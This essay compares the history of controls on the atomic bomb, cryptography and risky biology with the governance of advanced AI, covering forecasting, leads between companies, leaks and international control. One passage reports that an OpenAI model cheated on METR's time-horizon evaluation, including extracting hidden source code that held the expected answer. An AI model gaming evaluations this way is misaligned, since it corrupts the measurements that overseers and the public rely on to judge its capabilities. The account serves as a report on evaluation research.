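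No known outbreak has come from the kinds of experiment that the letter asked scientists to stop, and Watson, who had signed it, soon called it a mistake. The precautions may have prevented an outbreak, just as warnings about the spread of the bomb may have helped to limit it. But the NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979, and scientists have since done a great deal of this work with ordinary precautions. If the rules had been preventing serious harm, that harm should have appeared as they were loosened. No government has run a similar test for the bomb by abandoning safeguards.

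### "Born secret" information and the NSA

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two people to communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. Until then governments had done nearly all advanced work on codes. The NSA regarded the technique as classified even though its inventors had used no secret material, according to an internal agency history quoted in Stanford's alumni magazine (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014).

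In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's work, and warned that publishing research on codes might break arms export laws. He gave only his home address, and a Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but told Hellman that if a court found him guilty, the university could not pay his fine or serve a jail sentence for him. Because a long court case would have been harder for his students, Hellman presented their papers himself that October, and the government took no action.

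In April 1978 the Patent Office, at the NSA's request, ordered George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee to keep his encryption device secret. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed it. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, a case study for the National Academies, reports that the office withdrew the order in June after protests. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, admitted that the material was already in print.

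Inman wanted a power like the one the government had over atomic information. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power are "Restricted Data" unless the government releases them. Such information is therefore secret from the moment someone thinks of it, and lawyers call it "born secret" or "born classified". In other fields, a document becomes secret only after an official decides to classify it.

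Congress had not set out to create such a rule. The first draft of the act favoured the free circulation of basic science, but senators changed it in the spring of 1946, after news of Soviet spying in Canada and the United States. Their committee wrote that the secrets were "matters of science and engineering that other nations can and will discover", and that secrecy would protect them only temporarily. The senators expected the bomb to spread, but chose the strictest secrecy law in American history to gain time.

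Nobody was sure whether the rule applied to private citizens. Richard Hewlett, the Department of Energy's chief historian, found that the Atomic Energy Commission avoided the question for years because nearly everyone doing such work was its contractor. The question became pressing in 1960, when companies wanted to develop centrifuges with their own money. By 1964 the commission's staff were claiming authority over information from people who had never worked on a government project. The House Committee on Government Operations printed Hewlett's study in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) because it feared that regulation or agreement would give codes the same status.

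By then the born-secret rule for atomic information was itself being challenged in court. In March 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the reporter Howard Morland had pieced together without access to secrets. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. No higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

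Inman first sought a law on the atomic model, but the NSA history describes the proposal as "dead on arrival". President Carter's administration wanted the Pentagon to have less control over research, and Congress wanted it to have less control over trade. The House committee found "no shred of evidence" that ideas about codes were born classified. By 1980 Inman had told the committee that policing ideas would be extraordinarily difficult, and that no system would work unless researchers agreed to it.

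Inman got a voluntary system. In 1981 a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university officials, together with the NSA's general counsel, recommended that authors send papers to the NSA when they sent them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes, and authors could refuse. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared the scheme would become compulsory. By 1982 the NSA had read about 46 papers, objected to two and settled both cases with the authors. Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy this, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year, and an agency that understood them all. Inman recalled that the system lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as people found more uses for encryption.

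### Why strong encryption spread anyway

Secrecy did not prevent independent discovery. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, worked out the main ideas of public-key encryption in the early 1970s, and the work stayed secret until 1997. American academics found the same ideas on their own within a few years, much as Soviet physicists had with the chain reaction.

Encryption also needs no uranium or plutonium. Obtaining those materials had delayed the Soviet Union for years after it stole a bomb design. Davida told the House committee that with microprocessors, engineers could turn an abstract method into a working machine almost overnight. Publishing a cryptographic idea therefore gave a rival most of what it needed, which made the NSA's argument for secrecy stronger than the Manhattan Project's but also made secrecy harder to enforce.

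Law-abiding people also wanted strong cryptography. Hellman argued that banks and companies would need it as they moved their business onto computers, and that a heavily computerised country had the most to lose from weak codes. Banks and companies had no use for atomic bombs, so the military had far fewer opponents in 1946.

The NSA had more success with methods other than censorship. It pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48 in the Data Encryption Standard, which banks and businesses adopted. The NSA and IBM compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the compromise made the standard 256 times easier to break by trial and error. In 1979 Inman called the claim that his agency had weakened the standard "totally false". Export rules kept stronger products out of foreign markets until the late 1990s.

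Inman later said that foreign governments adopted the new codes more slowly than he had feared, because few buyers wanted them. He was right that strong encryption would spread but expected the damage too soon, whereas most forecasters expected the Soviet bomb later than it came. He also told Corrigan-Gibbs that he would now care more about getting good encryption to companies quickly. After watching a documentary in which Manhattan Project scientists explained why they had carried on after Germany's defeat, Hellman decided that he too had first chosen what he wanted to do and then found reasons for it. He thought he would still have published most of his work.

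### The dispute over bird flu papers

After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, the US National Academies asked a committee under the MIT geneticist Gerald Fink how to stop terrorists from exploiting biology. The Fink report of 2004, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review in advance, such as those that would make a germ more contagious or a vaccine ineffective. The committee wanted universities to review them through the biosafety committees that had grown out of Asilomar. It left decisions on publication to scientists and journals, advised by a new national board.

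By 2011, two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. It had never made such a request before. In January 2012, its members said that physicists had faced a similar situation in the 1940s.

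They were asking for something that physicists had managed only with the cooperation of nearly everyone in the field. Fouchier had already described his main results at a conference in Malta. The board could only advise. Under a 1985 presidential directive, classification was the government's proper means of controlling basic research, and nobody had classified this work. Officials also found no practical way to give the full papers only to the health researchers who needed them.

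Supporters of publication argued that the details would help laboratories spot dangerous changes in wild viruses and test vaccines. Opponents feared that someone would copy the work or let a virus escape. A World Health Organization meeting in February, attended mostly by flu specialists, favoured full publication. In March the board considered revised papers and approved Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence, and both papers were out by the end of June. Meanwhile, 39 flu researchers had announced a pause in such experiments, which was planned for 60 days but lasted a year.

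Nobody is known to have misused the papers since, but neither that nor the absence of a pandemic shows who was right about the risk of such a rare event. Biology falls between the bomb and encryption in how easily others can reproduce the work. A virus copies itself, so a rival needs no enormous factory, but following a published method still takes laboratory skill, as most of the beginners in the 2026 trial found.

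The American government then turned from papers to funding. In 2014 it stopped paying for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and in 2017 it replaced this pause with case-by-case review. President Trump ordered a stricter policy in May 2025. The NIH immediately stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The magazine Reason (2025) reported that the White House had missed its deadline for the full policy.

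The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes. Most of these outcomes are close to those the Fink committee identified 22 years earlier, so the concerns have changed little, but a ban has replaced review for the worst cases. An independent board, due by mid-October, will examine borderline proposals. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

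The ban covers only federally funded work, and the policy's drafters acknowledge that stopping privately funded research would require new legislation. It does not prohibit purely computational research unless foreign entities of concern take part. Journals remain free to decide what to print, though the policy suggests that editors consider stricter review. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's experiments would probably not get federal funding today, but if someone else paid for them, a journal could still publish the results.

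### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The social control of technology*, the British historian of science David Collingridge (1980) explained why controls come at the wrong time. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but cannot foresee its effects. Once the effects are clear, industries and habits depend on the technology and it is hard to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that harms often become visible only after a technology is in wide use. Collingridge advised relying less on prediction and choosing technologies and policies that people can easily correct later.

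By 1945, Bush, Conant and Stimson had predicted that the monopoly would end, and the Franck committee had warned of an arms race, whereas this account implies that officials knew too little to act. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) points out that the bomb's destructive power led governments to attempt international control at once.

*my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, nevertheless applies Collingridge's dilemma to the bomb. It argues that there was no consensus on the threat at first, since Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control and Stalin apparently never considered it. It says that by the time a consensus formed, governments had built too much around the weapon. This is fair as history, but it stretches Collingridge's idea. Stalin wanted a bomb because he understood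 what it could do. He and Truman did not trust each other to keep an agreement, and better predictions about the technology would not have changed that.

The dilemma fits the details of the bomb's spread much better. The consultants of 1946 did not know that small centrifuges would work, and suppliers tightened their export rules only after India's nuclear explosion in 1974.

Efforts to control the bomb in 1946 failed because the Soviet Union was racing to catch up. By Collingridge's argument, control should have been easiest then, since the United States had about nine bombs, no other country had any, and no civil industry depended on reactors. He did count competition among the things that make a technology hard to change, but competition had made the bomb hard to control before it was a year old. Governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after five countries had tested bombs,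 when the United States and the Soviet Union had found a shared interest in stopping other countries from getting them.

The biologists at Asilomar came closest to following Collingridge's advice, five years before he published it. They did not know how dangerous their experiments were, so they adopted strict rules that the NIH could relax as evidence came in. If the rules proved needlessly strict, laboratories would lose only some time. A government that stopped work on the bomb in 1946 and then learned that its rival had carried on would have lost much more.

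## AI compared with the atomic case: forecasts, leads and leaks

The biologists at Asilomar used the bomb as a warning, but since about 2015 some researchers have studied its history for evidence of how the development of advanced AI might go. They have asked whether anyone can foresee such a technology in time to act, how long the first developer stays ahead, and how quickly that developer's ideas reach rivals.

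### Szilard as a test case

Katja Grace wrote her 2015 study of Leo Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, to find out whether he had predicted nuclear weapons years ahead and reduced the danger. She was answering the objection that AI safety work differs from almost every past effort that succeeded. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), a page from a research project Grace helped to found, lists the features that supposedly make success unlikely: the threat is new, the prediction is complicated, respected scientists are mostly unconcerned, the remedy is useful for little else, and those working on it get little feedback and must start at least fifteen years early.

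AI Impacts judged Szilard's secret patent a "reasonably good example" of such an effort, because other scientists took little interest in the danger for at least five years and Szilard could not expect to learn from small accidents along the way. The timing fits less well, because the bomb came eleven years after the patent, though he may have expected it to take longer.

Leo Szilard's predictions were more successful than his actions. The letter that he and Albert Einstein sent to Roosevelt in 1939 led to the government's uranium committee, but MIRI concludes that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American project. Ord gives more of the credit to Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, who had a worked-out result to present. Oliphant flew to the United States in 1941 to find out why nobody had replied to the British report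 on the bomb, and learned that the committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, had filed it away without showing it to his scientists.

Grace's study shows that someone can see such a danger coming and act on it early. It cannot show how often early action works, since she studied Szilard because he had been right. MIRI also had an interest in the answer, and it noted that nobody had independently checked the conclusions. The comparison is also dated. In 2015 people who worried about advanced AI could plausibly compare themselves with Szilard in 1934, but by 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was publicly asking for a slower pace.

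### What an AI forecast is a forecast of

Gordin draws a less encouraging lesson for people who forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The Americans of the 1940s had one rival to watch and already knew the details of the one technology involved, and they still got the date wrong. Forecasters of AGI do not agree on what they are predicting, largely because nobody knows what such a system would be like. Much of the evidence is also secret, though it is now held by companies rather than armies. Gordin advises readers to ask exactly what each number estimates.

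That advice is sound, but a precise definition may not be enough. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon METR measured depended on how it scored such attempts.

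| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Time horizons have been doubling roughly every four months, so the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress. When METR excluded the cheating, the interval ran from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR called none of the figures robust. It judged from the long-term trend and from other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

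Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a straight line on METR's chart does not have to mean steady progress.

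Atomic scientists, by contrast, predicted the bomb's power better than its cost. The British report of July 1941 predicted that a uranium bomb would equal about 3,600 tons of TNT. The actual bomb was about four times as powerful, and it used five or six times as much uranium-235 as predicted. Ord calculates that the American uranium plants cost more than forty times what the report had estimated for a similar purpose. An AI company can decide what to spend on training before it starts, but it cannot predict what the model will be able to do. In METR's case, outside testers could not determine this even after the model was trained.

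### How recent forecasts have fared

The Soviet bomb came earlier than most forecasters expected, and AI has likewise advanced faster than many experts expected. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with a record of accurate forecasting, reported in 2026 that recent test results suggested the median expert it surveyed was substantially underestimating progress.

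A bigger surprise came that November, after METR had spent mid-August to late October inside Anthropic studying how much the company's own AI was speeding up its research. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

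Mowshowitz puts this result several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. In the same month the technology writer Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the scenario greatly overestimated progress, citing figures from OpenAI and Google on the research tasks that AI completes inside those companies. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could finish 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than the scenario or METR's trend implied.

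Both could be right, because they measured different things. METR's study of Anthropic relied on an index of tasks that are easy to check, and METR warned that the index might exaggerate the improvement. Naam looked at work in which success is harder to define. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in the title of METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that such capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

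Forecasters in the 1960s made a comparable mistake when they took the number of countries able to build a bomb as the number that would have one. A model's score shows what it can do on a clean task, much as a country's reactors and engineers showed what it could build, but neither reliably predicts what happens next. Countries chose restraint and could maintain it for decades, whereas models' weakness at open-ended work may be temporary. Naam provides good evidence of a gap in 2026, but it covers only a few months at two companies, so it is a poor basis for predicting that the gap will last.

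Gordin found that in the late 1940s the people who knew the most secrets tended to expect the bomb later. In AI the pattern has reversed, and people inside the companies often expect faster progress than outsiders do. Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to twelve times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees had given them with little thought and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company equally. Insiders are worth listening to because they can see unreleased models, but many also own shares, and Anthropic was preparing to go public when METR was studying it.

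Outsiders cannot easily check who is right. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from METR's report, and Infobae says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, arguing that it could speed up other developers. Groves was in a similar position in 1945, when he could not tell Congress about the ore monopoly behind his long estimates. METR at least told readers that evidence was missing and they would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

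### Why a four-month lead is not a short version of a four-year one

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. Gordin notes that no country has ever built its first bomb in less time than the Manhattan Project took, even though later countries knew a bomb was possible. By Ord's dates for later weapons, the second country caught up sooner each time. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb one year after the first American hydrogen bomb, and a true hydrogen bomb after three years. Ord puts the Soviet intercontinental missile a year behind the American one, though the Soviet missile made the first successful long-range flight, in August 1957.

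A lead in AI is usually measured by comparing closed models with open-weight ones. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers use it over the internet. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produces. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated the lag at four to seven months, but only for cybersecurity tasks.

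| Technology | What ends the lag | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | Soviet test in 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | Soviet test in 1953 or 1955 | 1 to 3 years |
| AI, general ability | An open-weight model matches the best closed one | About 4 months |
| AI, cyber tasks only | An open-weight model matches the best closed one | 4 to 7 months |

The figures for the AI lead and the atomic monopoly measure different events, so their ratio of about one to twelve is not a fair comparison of how long the two leads lasted. After the Soviet test, one more government had the bomb, and every other country still had to build its own plants. When an open-weight model catches up, everyone with suitable computers gets the ability at once, including people who could never have trained the model. No event in the history of the bomb spread the finished weapon that widely.

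The AI lag also depends on whether companies publish their models. If the developers of the best open-weight models kept their next ones private, the measured lag would grow even though nobody had become slower at building AI. The lag is therefore a poor measure of how far one company or country is behind another.

Leading companies also have better models than the ones they sell. Anthropic had earlier reported that its progress was 1.7 times as fast as before, and METR's figure was higher partly because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. An outsider who compares only released models will underestimate the leader's advantage. Test scores can also understate that advantage if a follower trains its models to do well on commonly used tests.

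Even an accurate estimate of the lag in months would not show how much better the leader's model was. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, a rival four months behind trails by as much progress as a rival eight months behind would have at the old pace.

The physical differences explain much of this. Glaser (2025), in a lecture to American physicists, described the dual-use technologies of the last century as often large and bulky, funded and controlled by governments, and with civil and military forms that an observer had some chance of telling apart. An AI model's weights are a computer file. Training the model takes enormous numbers of chips, but running it takes far fewer, and copying it costs almost nothing.

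### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Researchers care about leads partly because the leader might use its lead to make its technology safe. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on the lessons of the atomic spies, cites a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which the danger is greatest when competitors are hostile, know about one another's progress and are close together in the race. The essay also cites a later model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, in which a close race is sometimes safer, because a competitor far behind may think that cutting corners on safety is its only chance of winning.

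The history of the bomb gives the first idea little support. The United States had a lead of four years and used much of it to build more bombs. Its wartime scientists had an even larger lead over Germany but did not know it. Ord describes how, in 1943, some of the leading scientists feared that Germany had a reactor and might poison Allied food with radioactive material, so they began theoretical work on doing the same to Germany. They dropped it when they decided that such an attack was unlikely. A reader of the essay asked how a project without spies would know that it was in the lead, and argued that it would have to assume its rivals were at least level and spend as little as possible on safety.

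AI companies know more about their rivals than the Manhattan Project did, because they can test rivals' products the day they are released. But they do not know what their rivals are holding back, and METR's work at Anthropic shows that this can be a lot.

### How fast ideas leak

Ord guesses that even if an AI company were as secure as Los Alamos, its key ideas would leak "in roughly 2 months to 2 years". Rivals would then be just behind, and the company would have almost no time for safety research at the end. He concludes that companies must do that research as they go.

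Ord's own dates only partly fit his guess. The Soviet Union had a summary of the British report on the bomb within two months. But the Soviets took almost three years to learn the value of plutonium from their spies, and three years and eight months, counted from Szilard's discovery of the right layout, to learn that natural-uranium reactors could work. Ord's upper limit is too low for some of the most important ideas, probably because the Soviet project was tiny until 1943 and had few people who could ask spies the right questions. He admits that the Soviet Union may have been a special case, since it could recruit idealistic communists in British and American universities.

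AI companies have often learned from their rivals without spying. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users but announced that the method worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model of comparable ability. Ord counts the fact that a bomb was feasible among the most important atomic secrets, and an AI company reveals the equivalent whenever it launches a product.

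R1's release also started a dispute about distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. OpenAI said that month that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with its models. DeepSeek later said that it had not trained R1 by copying OpenAI's reasoning, though the underlying model's training data included web pages that may have contained AI-written text. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic is a competitor with an interest in the charge, and the number of exchanges does not show how much the copying helped. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities through its answers, and the atomic case has no real counterpart to this. It works only on models that customers can use, so a company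 can delay the copying by delaying a model's release.

Conventional theft happens as well. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files on the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while planning to start his own company in China. In early 2023 an intruder read messages on an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed their technology. The public learned of it only in July 2024, from the *New York Times*. Neither case involved a finished model. But a company may not notice a theft, or may prefer not to announce it, so the true number of thefts may be higher than the number known.

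*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives a reason to think stolen ideas matter less in AI than they did for the bomb. If progress comes mainly from training larger models on more chips, a rival that steals a clever idea still lacks the chips, just as the Soviet Union could not use a stolen design until it had plutonium. Engineering details, which are what Ding took, would then be worth more than theories. Ideas still seem to count, though, since DeepSeek caught up with R1 under American restrictions on the chips it could buy. The argument also doesn't apply to theft of the weights themselves, because the expensive training has already been done.

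The essay adds that some of the most valuable knowledge is hard to write down. A spy could hardly photograph an experienced researcher's sense of which projects are worth trying, but a rival can hire the researcher. In the summer of 2025 Meta recruited leading people from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a new laboratory, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. California, where much of the industry is based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, whereas Groves could keep his scientists behind a fence in New Mexico during the war.

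Trying to stop such movement can backfire. The essay cites Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer whom the United States deported in the 1950s on unproven suspicions of disloyalty, and who then built missiles for China. Secrecy about AI models also prevents outsiders from examining them and helping to find their faults. The essay still concludes that people worried about AI safety should probably oppose espionage, because it narrows leads and makes competitors more hostile.

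Ord's practical advice holds up better than the guess behind it. Ideas and abilities have spread between AI companies within months, near the short end of his range, but mostly through product launches, published research, copying and hiring, none of which Los Alamos had. Better protection against spies would therefore close only one route. A company that postponed safety research until its models became dangerous could not count on even the four-year lead the United States had with the bomb.

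## AI and the atomic precedent for international control

People who want governments to control advanced AI together often look back to the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under an international authority. The plan was also used as a precedent earlier. In 1972 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* presented the reasons for its failure as useful preparation for SALT II, the second round of American and Soviet talks on limiting long-range missiles.

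### Why the plan of 1946 won support and still failed

For a short time, powerful people in the United States, then the only country with the bomb, seriously considered giving it up. Zaidi and Dafoe think this was possible because the bomb was so destructive that ordinary policy looked inadequate, and because the war had left people ready for new international bodies such as the United Nations. Supporters of international control had different motives. The physicists wanted to prevent an arms race. Some officials expected the talks to fail and wanted the public to blame the Soviet Union, while Secretary of State James Byrnes was partly trying to keep Congress from controlling atomic diplomacy. Those with tactical motives gave up as soon as the talks stalled.

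Public support for international control was also unsteady. In surveys from September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought other countries would soon build one anyway. Most Americans therefore agreed with the Franck committee that the bomb would spread, but opposed the openness that the committee's argument implied. In February 1946, news of Soviet spying turned many people against international control.

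General Groves's forecasts of a long American monopoly also did damage. They gave Truman little reason to hurry, and Zaidi and Dafoe trace his confidence in early 1946 directly to Groves. Bernard Baruch and his advisers preferred no agreement to a compromise because they thought the United States would dominate atomic weapons for decades. Secrecy kept better-informed people from correcting such mistakes. For example, a military plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs when the country had fewer than ten.

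Zaidi and Dafoe do not believe that better information would have saved the plan. Control had to come in stages, and each stage would have favoured one side. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the plan asked it to give up both at the start. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to bomb. Andrei Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

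Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine international control succeeding only if history had been very different, for example if Stalin had died in late 1945 or if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong. They acknowledge that they are studying a single case, mostly through American sources. Only the United States had the bomb at the time, so the case is weaker evidence about two countries that both have advanced AI.

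### An IAEA or a Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI

*Governance of superintelligence*, published in May 2023 by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international authority for the most powerful AI projects. Like the IAEA, to which they compared it, the authority would inspect systems and require audits, and it could restrict how the systems were used. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, supported a similar agency, as Afina and Lewis (2023) noted in an article arguing against the idea. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also pointed to the IAEA as a guide. In 2026 his biographer Sebastian Mallaby called for an AI equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*.

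The OpenAI leaders were asking for more than the IAEA can do. The IAEA can report violations, but it cannot stop a government from building a plant. It also mainly inspects countries without the bomb, because the five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept inspection only at sites they choose. An agency that limited the most capable AI would have to start with the United States and China, which lead in AI.

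The nuclear precedents for restraining the leaders are the Baruch Plan and the later agreements between the superpowers. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, cites the Baruch Plan as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty, and the SALT agreements as evidence that bitter rivals can still cooperate. But by the time of the first SALT agreements, in 1972, each side had enough missiles to survive an attack and strike back, and the agreements let both sides keep those missiles. An AI agreement that left each country with roughly what it had would resemble SALT, but an agreement to stop development would require countries to give up much more.

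The nuclear record better supports Mallaby's idea if its purpose is to keep dangerous AI from third countries. While they were still enemies, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep the bomb from spreading to more countries. They also had to offer those countries help with civil nuclear power in return.

### Sabotage and nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends nonproliferation mainly against "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Under their proposal, governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track fissile material. AI companies would protect their model weights from theft and block malicious uses, as firms that make DNA to order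 screen out known pathogens.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence between the great powers. They argue that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the leading powers' position.

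The history of the bomb gives this idea limited support. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it could rise, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the United States did not strike the Soviet programme before 1949 because the public was tired of war, the attack would probably have started a general war, and planners did not know enough about the targets. American officials also thought they had years left to act. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947.

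Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and Iraq then secretly turned to enrichment. A large data centre is easier to find than a Soviet plant was in 1948, but a government would also have to judge whether the work inside was about to give a rival a decisive advantage. The CIA misjudged a similar question about the Soviet Union even though it had shipping papers from a supplier.

### The case against nonproliferation

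The political scientist Michael Horowitz and the researcher Lauren Kahn reject nuclear non-proliferation as a model for governing AI in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that nobody controls any input to AI the way governments control enriched uranium, and that AI's military value grows gradually. They would rather strengthen existing regulators and standards bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

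In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They think nonproliferation would be infeasible to enforce, and that trying would concentrate AI in a few companies whose failure could then do great harm. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's defences where attacks arrive. Email filters, for example, can stop fraudulent messages whichever model wrote them.

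Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, takes a middle position in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She recommends that governments and companies prepare defences during the "adaptation buffer", the time between a leading company first reaching a dangerous capability and that capability becoming widely available. They would have to work quickly, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

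Resilience offers more protection against some uses of AI than it did against the bomb. The Franck committee's plan to scatter American industry and people became hopeless once hydrogen bombs existed. Defenders have better prospects against AI-assisted hacking, because a company can fix a fault in its software before an attacker finds it. An engineered epidemic would be harder to contain, though vaccines and early detection could still save many people.

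### Chips and fissile material

The comparison is strongest on physical inputs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a large AI model needs advanced chips. The United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power, according to a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. One Taiwanese company dominates the making of the most advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch company. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge this concentration but expect it to be temporary. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better methods let developers do more with the chips they have.

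Horowitz and Kahn are less convincing when they contrast chips with nuclear materials, which they describe as finite and geographically concentrated. Uranium ore is common, and enrichment was the harder step until the centrifuge made it easier. Chips are therefore more like enrichment plants than ore. The nuclear record suggests that controlling such equipment can delay a determined government by some years and may stop an incompetent one, but that the delay shrinks as engineering improves.

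Chips are also harder to regulate than fissile material because the same chips can train one model after another, while every bomb needs its own fissile material. Nuclear inspectors can work with a rough figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium for a weapon, but nobody knows how many chips it takes to train a dangerous model, and the number falls as methods improve.

### Model weights and bomb designs

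Hendrycks and colleagues compare the protection of model weights with controls on other sensitive information, such as weapon designs. A country with a stolen bomb design still had to make the plutonium, but a thief who copies a model's weights needs only enough chips to run the model.

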